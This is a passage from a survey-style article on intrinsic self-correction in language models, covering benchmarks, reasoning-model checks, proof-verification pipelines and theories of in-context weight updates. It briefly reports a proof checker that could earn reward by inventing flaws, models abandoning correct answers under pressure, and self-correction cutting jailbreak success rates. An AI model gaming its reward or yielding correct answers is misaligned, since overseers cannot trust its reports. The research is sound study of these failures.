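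The effect was larger in programming. After training on a different set of problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 86 of the 164 HumanEval problems at first and 106 after revision. It fixed 25 programs and broke five.

Kumar and colleagues also compared SCoRe with voting, allowing each method 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. They trained the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds may help less. Training also requires known answers, although the model doesn't see them when it is used after training.

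### Checks within a single response

Reasoning models usually learn from a simpler reward. The model writes a long response, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and training raises or lowers the probability of the whole response. If a model miscalculates, writes "Wait", redoes the calculation and gets the right answer, training makes the whole response more probable, including the "Wait" and the correction, although nobody has marked where the error was.

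DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a model with only pretraining and learned to check its own work in this way (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*). Developers can teach this checking to models as small as 1.5 billion parameters by training them on a larger model's responses. According to *Self-Verification Dilemma*, pretrained models already produce such checks occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes them more frequent and apparently more effective.

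When the reward depends only on the final answer, useful and pointless checks in the same response get the same reward. If a model solves a problem and then confirms its answer five times, training reinforces all five confirmations. This may be one reason reasoning models check their work so much.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* tests whether models correct an error in their own text as readily as the same error in a user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user's message contains only the question. The benchmark inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's response, and the model continues from there.

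The benchmark has three parts:

- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers.
- 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake.
- 448 mathematics solutions containing genuine errors by a language model.

The table shows the percentage of times models reached the right answer. The first figure in each pair is for errors in the user's message and the second for errors in the model's own text.

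| Test | 14 open models, average | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 / 49.9 | 82.2 / 69.2 | 99.7 / 42.7 |
| GSM8K solutions | 88.1 / 18.3 | 88.4 / 32.8 | 97.4 / 65.5 |
| Genuine model errors | 62.0 / 20.0 | 38.2 / 8.0 | 87.7 / 57.6 |

The "blind spot" is the proportion of this ability that the model loses when the error is in its own text:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with own error)/(accuracy with user's error)

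Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot on the trivial questions is 1 − 42.7/99.7, or 57.2%. Averaged over the three tests, its blind spot is 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's is 52.5%. The 64.5% average mentioned earlier is for the 14 open models, none of which was tested as a reasoning model.

These models can clearly identify 1 + 1 = 3 as false, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. But the two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. The model has to respond to a user's message, whereas it can stop after writing "The answer is 3." itself. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

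Adding "Wait" after the error makes stopping less natural. It reduced the blind spot of the open models by 89.3% on average, without training. Their accuracy with errors in their own text rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on the trivial questions, from 18.3% to 79.6% on GSM8K and from 20.0% to 50.4% on the genuine errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though usually less. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these gains don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

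The blind spot also doesn't measure how many ordinary mistakes models could have caught. When the researcher showed three small models mistakes from their own earlier responses as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4% to 11%. They may not have been able to correct the rest.

### Where the blind spot comes from

*Self-Correction Bench* attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write sample responses usually leave out their false starts. In five common sets of such responses, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words.

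The researcher tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. The blind spot fell by 76%. On the GSM8K test, the model's accuracy with errors in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy with errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so part of the reduction in the blind spot came from the model doing worse on errors in the user's message.

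Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses answered 91.6% of GSM8K problems correctly when the error was in its own text and 88.9% when it was in the user's. Adding "Wait" brought some ordinary models almost level with reasoning models. When the error was in the model's own text, it raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy over the three tests from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

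### Recovering from inserted errors

Silver and colleagues inserted errors earlier in the response, when the model still had most of the problem to solve. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model changed a number, operation or phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text with no indication that it had been changed. In one successful case, Llama 3.3 70B had to calculate a worker's overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text said 1.5 times. The model calculated a rate of $15 an hour, detected that this contradicted the problem, and corrected it to $12.

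The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K for six of the seven models. In the last column, the altered opening came from a different model.

| Model | No error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
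| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most of the inserted errors. QwQ, also a reasoning model, did so only when it continued its own writing. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training tied checking to a particular writing style, so an opening written by another model didn't trigger it. They also caution that the inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes itself.

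The results were worse for small reasoning models on harder problems. Liao, Chen and colleagues (*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, 2025) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on AIME competition problems. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and made the model answer from that step alone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the final answer's accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong.

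This could partly reflect the difficulty of the problems, although the gap remained when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty. To test the effect directly, they took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. They compared this with a version in which they also changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The change reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

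This is a hard test because the altered text reads like a finished solution and is almost entirely correct. Liao and colleagues later built a benchmark of faulty first steps, on which accuracy fell by at most 11.4% across eight reasoning models.

### Do checks change the answer?

Most of the checks that reasoning models write don't change whether their answer is correct. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each place where a response gave a possible final answer. In over 90% of cases, the next possible answer was the same or equally correct. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases.

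The text the models wrote after their first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also checked their first answers more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These percentages understate how useful the checks are, because there is little to correct when most first answers are right. In a related experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first answer. Average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when the model continued, so continuing removed about a fifth of the errors. The percentages also leave out mistakes that the model fixes before its first answer, since the study counts those fixes as part of the first try.

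*Self-Verification Dilemma* also examined those earlier checks, using GPT-5 to classify the steps in four models' reasoning. About a third or more of the steps involved some kind of reflection. Of the steps that rechecked an earlier result, roughly 85% to 95% only confirmed it. The remaining 5% to 15% could still matter, because a response with 20 rechecks would contain one to three corrections on average. Skipping rechecks of a kind that had rarely found errors before reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

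Results also vary between problems. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), explicit rounds of reflection sharply raised a model's success rate on some AIME 2025 problems, but had no effect or lowered it on others.

### What training improves

The gains from reinforcement learning seem to come mostly from better first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. The smaller model's first answers improved by 7.7 points and the larger model's by 4.6, while the contribution of later checks grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This resembles the collapse that SCoRe was designed to prevent, although these models kept checking their answers.

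They found the same pattern in supervised training. For the same number of tokens, training on responses that contained six candidate answers gave results about four points better than training on responses cut off at the first. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that the extra text teaches a model more ways to solve a problem.

Kang and colleagues then varied the share of training examples in which the response corrected a wrong answer. The chance that Llama 3.1 8B would follow a wrong answer with a right one was 5.0% with no such examples and 5.3% when every example contained a correction. In *Self-Correction Bench*, by contrast, a few thousand examples greatly reduced the blind spot. The type of error may explain the difference. The benchmark uses inserted errors, many of which a model can fix as soon as it looks for them, while the mistakes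 in Kang and colleagues' experiment were the model's own, on problems that may have been too hard for it.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) calls checks that don't improve the answer "superficial reflection". It proposes training a model on its own critiques, then rewarding the quality of its reflections as well as the final answer.

### Writing, checking and repairing proofs

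A reward for the final answer is less useful in mathematics that requires proof, because a flawed argument can end in the right number. Several systems therefore repeat a loop in which a model writes a proof, looks for flaws and repairs them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop with prompts alone:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt stresses rigour and tells it to admit if the proof is incomplete.
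2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as an examiner and lists every critical error and every gap in the justification, without fixing them.
4. Optionally, it goes through this list and removes false alarms.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks and rejects one whose serious errors persist.

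The same model wrote and checked the solutions, without web search, code or any other tool. This loop of writing and checking solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and chose the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correction. The researchers repeated the whole loop to obtain each solution, which may have taken more computation than the 32 attempts. Gemini also nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so the second step helped partly by giving it more tokens for reasoning. Still, the evaluation group MathArena also found a gain when it ran the loop independently on a university competition, where Gemini scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7%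 without it.

Requiring five passes protects against occasional errors by the checker. If a flawed proof had a 30% chance of passing each check independently, it would pass all five only 0.24% of the time. The actual protection is weaker because checks by the same model aren't independent.

### Training a model to judge its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to call it correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They first trained the checker on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, giving it more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score. But the checker could earn full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score while inventing the flaws it reported, so the researchers trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws were real.

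They then trained the proof writer to assess its own work. Its reward, for a response in the right format, is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer scores it 0 and describes its flaws accurately, and nothing if the writer scores it 1. A perfect proof with a perfect assessment earns 1. The reward therefore favours honesty about a bad proof, but fixing the proof pays much more.

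After training, a single model wrote and checked the proofs, and Shao and colleagues describe no outside tool. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. The program selected the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its critiques, and had the model write a new proof for every pair. This was repeated until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the results. The model solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

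### Newer systems and formal checking

The maths Olympiad is no longer hard enough to separate the best systems. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 out of 42 the year before.

Developers have moved on to research problems, often with more help from outside the model. Aletheia, which runs on a version of Gemini Deep Think, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the FirstProof benchmark. It also searches the literature, as *Turing Agent* (2026) notes, so it isn't limited to what the model learned in training. Another system, Danus, runs several workers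 in parallel and adds a claim to their shared record only after a separate language-model verifier has reviewed it.

Other systems write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Aleph Prover, working with GPT-5.2, solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. Aleph Prover divides a problem into parts, checks each part in Lean and updates its plan. AxiomProver produced Lean proofs for all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam.

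| System | Checker | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang's loop | The same model | None |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The same model | None described |
| Aletheia | The same model in another role | Literature search |
| Danus | A separate language-model verifier | None needed for the review |
| Aleph Prover | Lean | Lean |
| AxiomProver | Lean | Lean |

Lean provides external feedback, so the last two systems aren't examples of intrinsic self-correction. Lean catches errors that a model would repeat, but developers still have to check that the proof establishes the right statement and uses only permitted assumptions. For Lean tasks, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* uses a program that compares the submission with a trusted version of the problem and restricts the axioms before Lean checks the proof.

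## How a model with fixed weights changes its answer

During self-correction the context grows, so the same weights give different probabilities for the next token. If θ is the weights and x is the question, the program samples the first answer, y₀, from

p_θ(y | x)

and the revised answer from

p_θ(y | x, y₀, f, s)

where f is the critique and s is the instruction to revise. In the gift-bag problem, f contained the correct total of $24, so the model only had to repeat a figure that was already in its context.

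Writing a critique also lets the model do more computation before it answers. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context and a feed-forward network processes the result. Llama 2 70B has 80 blocks, so it can do only a fixed amount of work before it chooses the next token. If it writes a 100-token critique first, it runs through the stack 100 more times, and it can write intermediate results in the critique and use them in its answer.

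Neither the longer context nor the extra computation guarantees a better answer. Two theories describe the change more precisely.

### Scored drafts as training data

In ordinary in-context learning, the prompt contains questions with their right answers, whereas in self-correction it contains drafts that may be wrong and critiques that give some indication of how good they are. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, combine the question, each draft and its score into a triplet (x, yᵢ, rᵢ). They ask whether a transformer with fixed weights could use these triplets the way a training algorithm uses people's preferences between responses.

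They study a toy task in which questions and answers are lists of numbers, and a simple linear model with weights W gives the prediction Wx. Suppose there are two drafts and y₁ has the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, gives the probability that y₁ is better as

P = exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)]

The loss is −log P, so it falls as the prediction gets closer to the better draft and further from the worse one.

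For example, let x be 1, the prediction 1, the better draft 2 and the worse draft 0. The two drafts are equally far from the prediction, so P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the prediction to 1.2. That raises P to 0.69 and lowers the loss to 0.37.

A transformer can get the same loss without changing W, by moving the drafts instead. If the prediction stays at 1 and both drafts move down by 0.2, to 1.8 and −0.2, their distances from it are the same as after the training step. In general, each draft becomes

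yᵢ′ = yᵢ − 2ηy₁ + 2η(β₁y₁ + β₂y₂)

where η is the step size, β₁ is P and β₂ is 1 − P. Wang and colleagues prove that an attention layer with two heads, which are parts that each select and combine information separately, can make this calculation. One head picks out the draft with the highest score, and the other computes the weighted average in brackets. To rank N drafts, their construction uses N − 1 blocks, each of which deals with the best remaining draft.

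The quality of the critique limits the gain. If the critic in the example scored the worse draft higher, the same step would move the prediction from 1 to 0.8, away from the better draft.

### Testing the theory of scored drafts

Wang and colleagues trained a 20-layer transformer on tasks of this kind. Its error fell as its context included more scored answers. Ordinary gradient descent did better with few answers, but the transformer did slightly better with 14. Replacing some of the scores with random numbers raised the transformer's error, and so did using only five layers. The result with five layers is consistent with a construction that needs many blocks.

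They also tested real language models on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Each model answered, judged whether its answer was biased, then answered again. This helped Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B on most kinds of bias, and Vicuna gained more on the kinds it judged more accurately. Revision helped for up to three rounds when the researchers supplied correct judgements, but performance got worse after about one round when the model relied on its own. A model with 1.8 billion parameters couldn't correct itself even with correct judgements.

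The method worked especially well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The models almost always judged correctly whether their responses were harmful. One attack's success rate against Vicuna fell from 95% to 1%, and another's from 91% to 29%.

These experiments support the lesson about critiques, but almost any theory would predict that better critiques lead to better revisions. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that pretraining on text produces them. It also assumes that every draft has a numerical score, whereas a typical critique is text that may be partly wrong.

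### An equivalent change to the weights

The second theory applies to any text in the context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare what a transformer block does with and without some extra text, such as a draft and a critique. For a given token, let a be the attention layer's output without the extra text and a′ its output with it. The feed-forward network starts by multiplying this output by a weight matrix W. Dherin and colleagues prove that the block gives exactly the same result if we leave out the extra text and add this patch to W:

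ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The formula requires a to be nonzero. It works because multiplying the patched matrix by a gives Wa + W(a′ − a), which is Wa′. The patch has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of aᵀ. Of all the patches that give the network the same input, this one changes W the least.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the attention output is a = (1, 0) without the critique and a′ = (2, 1) with it. Then Wa = (1, 0) and Wa′ = (4, 1). The patch has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), so the patched matrix has the rows (4, 2) and (1, 1). Multiplying the patched matrix by a gives (4, 1), the same result that W gives with the critique.

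Real blocks also add their input to their output, so they need a second patch to the network's bias terms, the numbers it adds after multiplying. Dherin and colleagues tested both patches in a 10-layer transformer. Its outputs with the patches differed from its outputs with the context by about a millionth.

Innocenti and Achour, in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, point out that the original analysis covered only the last token and the first block and didn't exactly match the standard transformer design. In December 2025 they extended it to every position, every block and the standard design. They confirmed the result for only one step of generation, in a 5-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems rather than in a language model. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that an exact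 patch also exists for a block like those in Google's Gemma models, as long as certain intermediate values aren't zero.

The patch is a mathematical equivalent that the computer never calculates when it runs the model. The patch also differs from token to token. If a second token's attention output changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the correct result is (5, 2), but the first token's patch gives (6, 2). Dherin and colleagues combined the patches for up to 100 tokens into one fixed matrix that approximated the context's effect on new tokens, but they tested this only in a one-block regression model. Any patch that depends on the context disappears when the context does. Whether such an implicit update counts as learning is a separate question.

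The theorem holds for any text and any weights, even those of an untrained model, so it can't explain why revision improves an answer. The patches for GPT-3.5's mistaken change from $75 to $37.50 on the yogurt problem are just as exact as those for a successful correction.

### Is the change a form of gradient descent?

Dherin and colleagues also show that as the context grows by one token at a time, the successive patched weights follow the formula for gradient descent:

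W_{i+1} = W_i − h∇L_i(W_i)

Here h is a step size and L_i is a loss that depends on the token just added. The paper acknowledges that this form follows algebraically from adding changes together, because we can write any series of changes this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. For example, if a weight w goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4, the losses −2w and w, with a step size of 1, produce those changes, although neither loss measures anything useful.

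A stronger claim is that the changes reduce error on a real task. Dherin and colleagues show that, with a simplified kind of attention and specially chosen weights, reading a set of examples is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared error. They also compared the implicit patches for ordinary attention with actual fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced test error in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. But this was again a model trained on regression problems.

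It's less clear whether models trained on ordinary text behave like this. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) both examine the question. Dherin and colleagues cite earlier evidence on each side. In one experiment, randomly labeling the examples in a prompt hardly reduced performance, which suggests that examples mainly help a model retrieve what it learned in pretraining. Later work found that larger models start to learn from switched labels. A direct test for self-correction would compare a language model that reads its scored drafts with a copy fine-tuned on them.

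### Why models overturn right answers

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured what happens inside language models when they revise their answers. They used yes/no questions from BoolQ and the prompt "Are you sure? Think and answer again." A conference version (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds DeepSeek models and gives the same explanations.

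The researchers found that models change their answers repeatedly. Over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. To look for similar changes inside Llama models, they used a tuned lens, a trained tool that converts the values at each layer into scores for the possible next tokens. The scores show which answer ranks highest at each layer. The top-ranked answer changed with an average frequency of 14.1% during revision, compared with 8.3% during the first response.

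In Llama 3 8B, "Are you sure?" also had nearly the same internal effect as "You are wrong." The effects differed by only 0.0186 on a measure where zero means identical. The researchers conclude that even a neutral question can act like a denial. But the two conversations are the same apart from the prompt, which may account for some of the similarity. Comparing both prompts with "You are right." would help show how much.

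To find out which text influenced the final answer most, the researchers removed one part of the context at a time and measured the change in the answer's log probability. The original question tended to matter most when the model kept a right answer, while the revision prompt was most often the largest influence when the model abandoned a right answer. This is partly expected, because the model would have had much less reason to change its answer without the revision prompt.

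The researchers tested two remedies. The first repeats the original question after the revision prompt. The second fine-tunes the model on a few conversations in which it had changed a correct answer, edited so that it keeps that answer. They used ten examples for the GPT models and four for Llama. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the corruption rate γ in brackets.

| Model | First answer | Revised | Revised, question repeated | Revised, after fine-tuning |
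|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 (11.3) | 83.6 (6.0) | 87.7 (0) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 | 62.5 (34.0) | 67.4 (23.1) | 76.2 (0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 49.2 (58.8) | 52.4 (52.8) | 70.3 (0) |

Repeating the question helped all three models, but revising their answers still lowered their accuracy. After fine-tuning, revision no longer did so, though for Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo this was mostly because they rarely changed their answers. Before fine-tuning, the figures imply that Llama changed about 67% of its wrong answers and 59% of its right ones, so whether an answer was wrong had little effect on whether Llama changed it. Afterwards, it corrected only about 2% of its wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correction rate fell from about 52% to 6%, while GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter of its mistakes.

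The fine-tuning also helped on some other tasks. On HumanEval, the programming test, GPT-4o's accuracy after revision rose from 72.6% to 82.6%. In AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, it rose only from 14.2% to 14.9%.

In AlfWorld, revision can also spoil a working plan. In one game, the model had to put two pillows on a sofa and succeeded by carrying them one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to pick up both at once, which the game doesn't allow. In other failures, the model forgot the format for commands or kept planning without acting. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote an average of 15.4 "think" steps in failed games and 5.3 in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues compare these failures to human perfectionism, cognitive overload and overthinking. The terms describe behavior, but the researchers worked from written logs and didn't measure an internal cause.

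### Does anything change besides the wording?

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* that a model hardly changes internally during moral self-correction, when it revises its text to be less offensive. They had Mistral 7B complete passages and revise its completions for up to ten rounds under instructions to avoid toxic language. They trained a classifier to recognise toxicity from the model's hidden states (the values each layer passes to the next) and used it to score those states during revision.

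The generated text's toxicity scores fell over several rounds, but the hidden states changed little. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is less toxic, the hidden states in the later layers scored between about 0.98 and 1.03. The wording also changed less than the drop in toxicity scores suggests, because for 87% of 300 passages the model tended to keep the offensive phrase and add inoffensive text after it. In one passage about a footballer who had called the opposing team "a bunch of cowards", the revisions kept the insult and added that many people found it insensitive.

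Liu and colleagues therefore propose that this kind of self-correction is superficial. But their own results show that small internal differences can matter. They could predict from the hidden states, with 88% to 98% accuracy, whether a new instruction would correct a biased answer. When an instruction included the right answer, the model always answered correctly, yet its hidden states still showed bias. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) instead attributes the improvement to repeated instructions reducing the model's uncertainty until its performance levels off.

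Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, found stronger evidence of an internal change. In six models, they subtracted the average hidden state during the first response from the average during the revised one. They compared this shift with a steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states for non-toxic and toxic text. The two pointed in similar directions, much more than expected by chance. An instruction to be more concise had a weaker effect.

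They then added the shift to the models' hidden states while the models wrote a first response, with no instruction to revise. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the revision instruction had. The comparison is biased towards the added shift, because the researchers report its best result across the several layers and strengths they tried. The experiment still shows that the shift can cause the change in behaviour.

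The two studies can be reconciled because a small shift can have a clear direction. Suppose a hidden state moves from (20, 0) to (20, 1), and (0, 1) is the non-toxic direction. The shift points exactly in that direction, but the cosine similarity between the whole state and the direction rises only from 0 to 0.05. This is about the gap Liu and colleagues measured.

Neither study shows that the models found faults in their drafts, since the instructions specified what kind of text to write. Lee and colleagues' models followed instructions to be offensive as readily as instructions to be respectful. When told to be respectful, Qwen2.5 7B lowered its average toxicity score from 0.573 to 0.191 in one round. When told to be offensive, it raised the score from 0.017 to 0.778 on a different set of passages.

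### Activity before a correction

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity changes before it corrects itself unprompted. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 responses in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted off topic, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the subject. Internal features associated with self-correction were already active during the off-topic text. Activity in another set, associated with words such as "mistake" and "apologize", started low, rose as the correction approached, and peaked just after it began. All 146 corrections succeeded, so these measurements can't show whether the same features are active when the model stays off topic.

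*Self-Correction Bench* identifies two internal mechanisms that affect whether a model corrects an error. The first is a direction in the hidden states that represents whose turn it is in the conversation. This direction may help explain why models correct a user's error more readily than their own. The second is a pathway that words such as "Wait" activate.

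## Whether self-correction is self-supervised learning

By the standard definition, self-correction is not self-supervised learning. When a chat model reviews an answer, no program computes a loss or updates the weights, so the next conversation starts with the same model. Whether self-correction is learning and whether it is self-supervised are separate questions. For example, training on photographs that people have labelled is learning but not self-supervised. Checking an answer by recovering a hidden number uses a self-supervised target without training the model.

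The table applies the earlier four-part test to six procedures.

| Procedure | Unlabelled data | Target computed from the data | Loss | Lasting weight update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Yes | Yes, the next or hidden token | Yes | Yes | Self-supervised learning |
| Prompted revision | Yes, the question | No, only the model's opinion | No | No | Inference |
| Hidden-condition check | Yes, the question | Yes, the hidden number or fact | No, only a match or mismatch | No | Inference with a self-supervised target |
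| Token revision in a diffusion model | Yes, the prompt | No, a new text has no original | No | No | Inference |
| Test-time training on a prompt | Yes, the prompt | Yes, the next token | Yes | Only until a reset | Temporary self-supervised learning |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own corrected answers | Yes, the questions | No, the model's own answers | Yes | Yes | Self-training with pseudo-labels |

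Diffusion models can learn to correct text through self-supervised training. ProSeCo trains a model to restore the original passage from the model's own faulty draft, and this training passes all four parts of the test if the passages are unlabelled. The trained model can then correct its own text without further learning, as the entry for diffusion models describes.

### Critiques and hidden words

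The hidden word in self-supervised learning comes from the text, so the model's mistakes can't change it, whereas a critique is the model's opinion of its draft and comes from the same weights as the draft. The text may still be false, as in the Sydney example, and criticizing it would then be correct.

Hidden-condition checks are the closest to masked prediction, because the model has to recover a fact removed from the question. But recovering that fact is only evidence that the answer is right, and the model's weights change only if developers use the result as a training reward, as in *DuPO*.

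In a looser sense, "self-supervised" describes any method that doesn't use human labels. Prompted revision meets that condition because its feedback doesn't come from human labels. But even this looser sense refers to ways of training a model, so it doesn't settle whether revision is learning.

### Does a better answer mean the model has learned?

In Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. This definition doesn't mention weights. Suppose the tasks are satisfiability problems, the measure is the share solved, and the experience is the model's draft and its check of that draft. Mistral Large nearly doubled its score this way in Stav and colleagues' experiment, so under this reading of the definition, it learned.

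The model improved only on problems it had just attempted, but Mitchell's definition concerns a class of tasks, so to meet it the model should also get better at the next formula. It might do so within the same conversation, but it can't in a new one, because neither the weights nor the context carries anything over. Researchers could test for improvement within a conversation by having a model revise its answers to ten formulas, then comparing its first attempt at an eleventh with its first attempt at the same formula in a new conversation.

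It is also doubtful whether a draft counts as experience. In intrinsic self-correction, the draft comes only from the question and the weights, so it gives the model more computation but no new evidence about the right answer. *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) likewise groups such methods under increased computation at test time. Similarly, someone who adds up a bill twice and catches a mistake has a better total but hasn't learned any arithmetic. Outside feedback, such as a failed software test, more plausibly counts as experience.

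### The debate over in-context learning

In-context learning is a closer precedent, because researchers already call it learning even though the weights stay fixed. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), the paper distinguishes an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks, from an inner loop, in which the model adapts to the examples in its prompt during inference. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognises one from training.

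In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that, under mild assumptions, a model pretrained on a mixture of tasks can efficiently pick up one of them from examples. They conclude that this is more a matter of recognising the task than learning it. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out that a few pairs of English and Spanish sentences can get a model to translate, although they don't fully specify how to translate, so the model must already have known most of what it needed. But the same paper reports that models also seem capable of "real learning", in which they infer a function from a large space of possibilities instead of choosing among skills they already have. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) find that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

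Some definitions of learning are broad enough to include self-correction. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses "in-context learning" for any model's ability to adapt to and learn from its context. A successful revision fits this description, but so does following an instruction to write in French. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists in-context learning as a new type of learning alongside supervised and reinforcement learning, but explains it as activating knowledge already in the parameters.

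De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, applies a formal definition called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner sees labelled examples and must then classify new ones. It has learned the task if

Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the error it may make and δ is the chance that it exceeds that error. Both must be below one half, and the condition must hold even if the new examples come from a different distribution. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner stores what it has learned, so a model with fixed weights can qualify.

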